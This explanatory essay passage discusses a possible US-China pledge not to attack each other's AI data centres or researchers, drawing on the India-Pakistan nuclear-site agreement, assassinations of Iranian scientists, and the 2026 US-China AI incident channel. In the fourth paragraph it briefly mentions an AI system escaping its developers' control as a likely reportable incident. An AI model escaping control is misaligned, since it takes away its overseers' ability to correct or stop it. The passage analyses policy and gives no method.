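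Even hostile neighbours can agree not to attack each other's nuclear sites, as India and Pakistan did on 31 December 1988. They promised not to damage each other's nuclear facilities, directly or indirectly, and not to encourage anyone else to do so. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, including after the Kargil conflict of 1999 and after four days of fighting in May 2025. During the 2025 fighting, rumours spread that India had struck a Pakistani nuclear storage site. India denied it, and the IAEA reported no release of radiation.

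The agreement has no inspectors, so each side has to trust the other's list. This matters less than it might, because an attack on a reactor would be obvious. Both countries also have other reasons to hold back, including the risk of nuclear retaliation and of fallout near their own borders, so nobody knows how much of the restraint comes from the agreement. An attack on a data centre would spread no radiation, so a similar promise about AI would have to work without the fear of fallout. But the United States and China could easily list their large data centres, since most are too big to hide, and exchanging lists could make the promise that Mazarr wants from them more concrete.

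A pledge not to attack researchers could not rely on lists, because a government that gave its rival the names and workplaces of its most important researchers would be giving it a target list. Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, the Iranian scientist who survived the 2010 attack, told the IAEA's general conference the next year that documents connected with UN and European sanctions had included the names and addresses of scientists who were later killed. He also suggested that the IAEA itself had been involved. Tobey found no evidence of this, but a government that had lost scientists would not quickly forget the complaint. The pledge would have to protect a category of people, such as everyone employed in AI research who is not taking a direct part in fighting.

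The United States and China now have a place to discuss such a pledge. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for incidents. The White House called these "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government called them "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both statements. Neither quoted passage defines an incident. An AI system that escapes its developers' control would presumably count, but it is unclear whether the death of a researcher or the unexplained failure of a training run would.

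Taiwan's United Daily News reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the first round of talks, and that the second would be on 27 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the governments would share testing methods and use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents. That would be useful if a model misbehaved, but the people in these talks are mainly economic officials, and covert action is the work of intelligence services, which rarely tell finance ministries about their operations.

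Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding would not protect researchers anyway, because humans ordered every known attack on a scientist.

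Checking a pledge about researchers would be much harder than checking limits on AI itself. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those using more than 10²². Inspectors could enforce this because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from few suppliers. The agreement would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

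A plan to kill someone needs no equipment that an inspector could count, so the other side would usually learn of a breach only when a researcher died. It would then have to decide whether the death was murder, who ordered it and whether to believe the denial. The rumours about dead American scientists in 2026 suggest how badly that could go. An incident channel could help, because a government could ask its rival about a death before accusing it publicly, and the rival could offer to help the police. Cooperation would prove little on its own, since a guilty government could also cooperate, but a refusal to help would be informative.

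Even an unverifiable pledge would help deter attacks, because it would give officials a reason to oppose an operation and make exposure more embarrassing. A government with no intention of attacking anyone would give up almost nothing by making one. By early December neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly proposed such a pledge.
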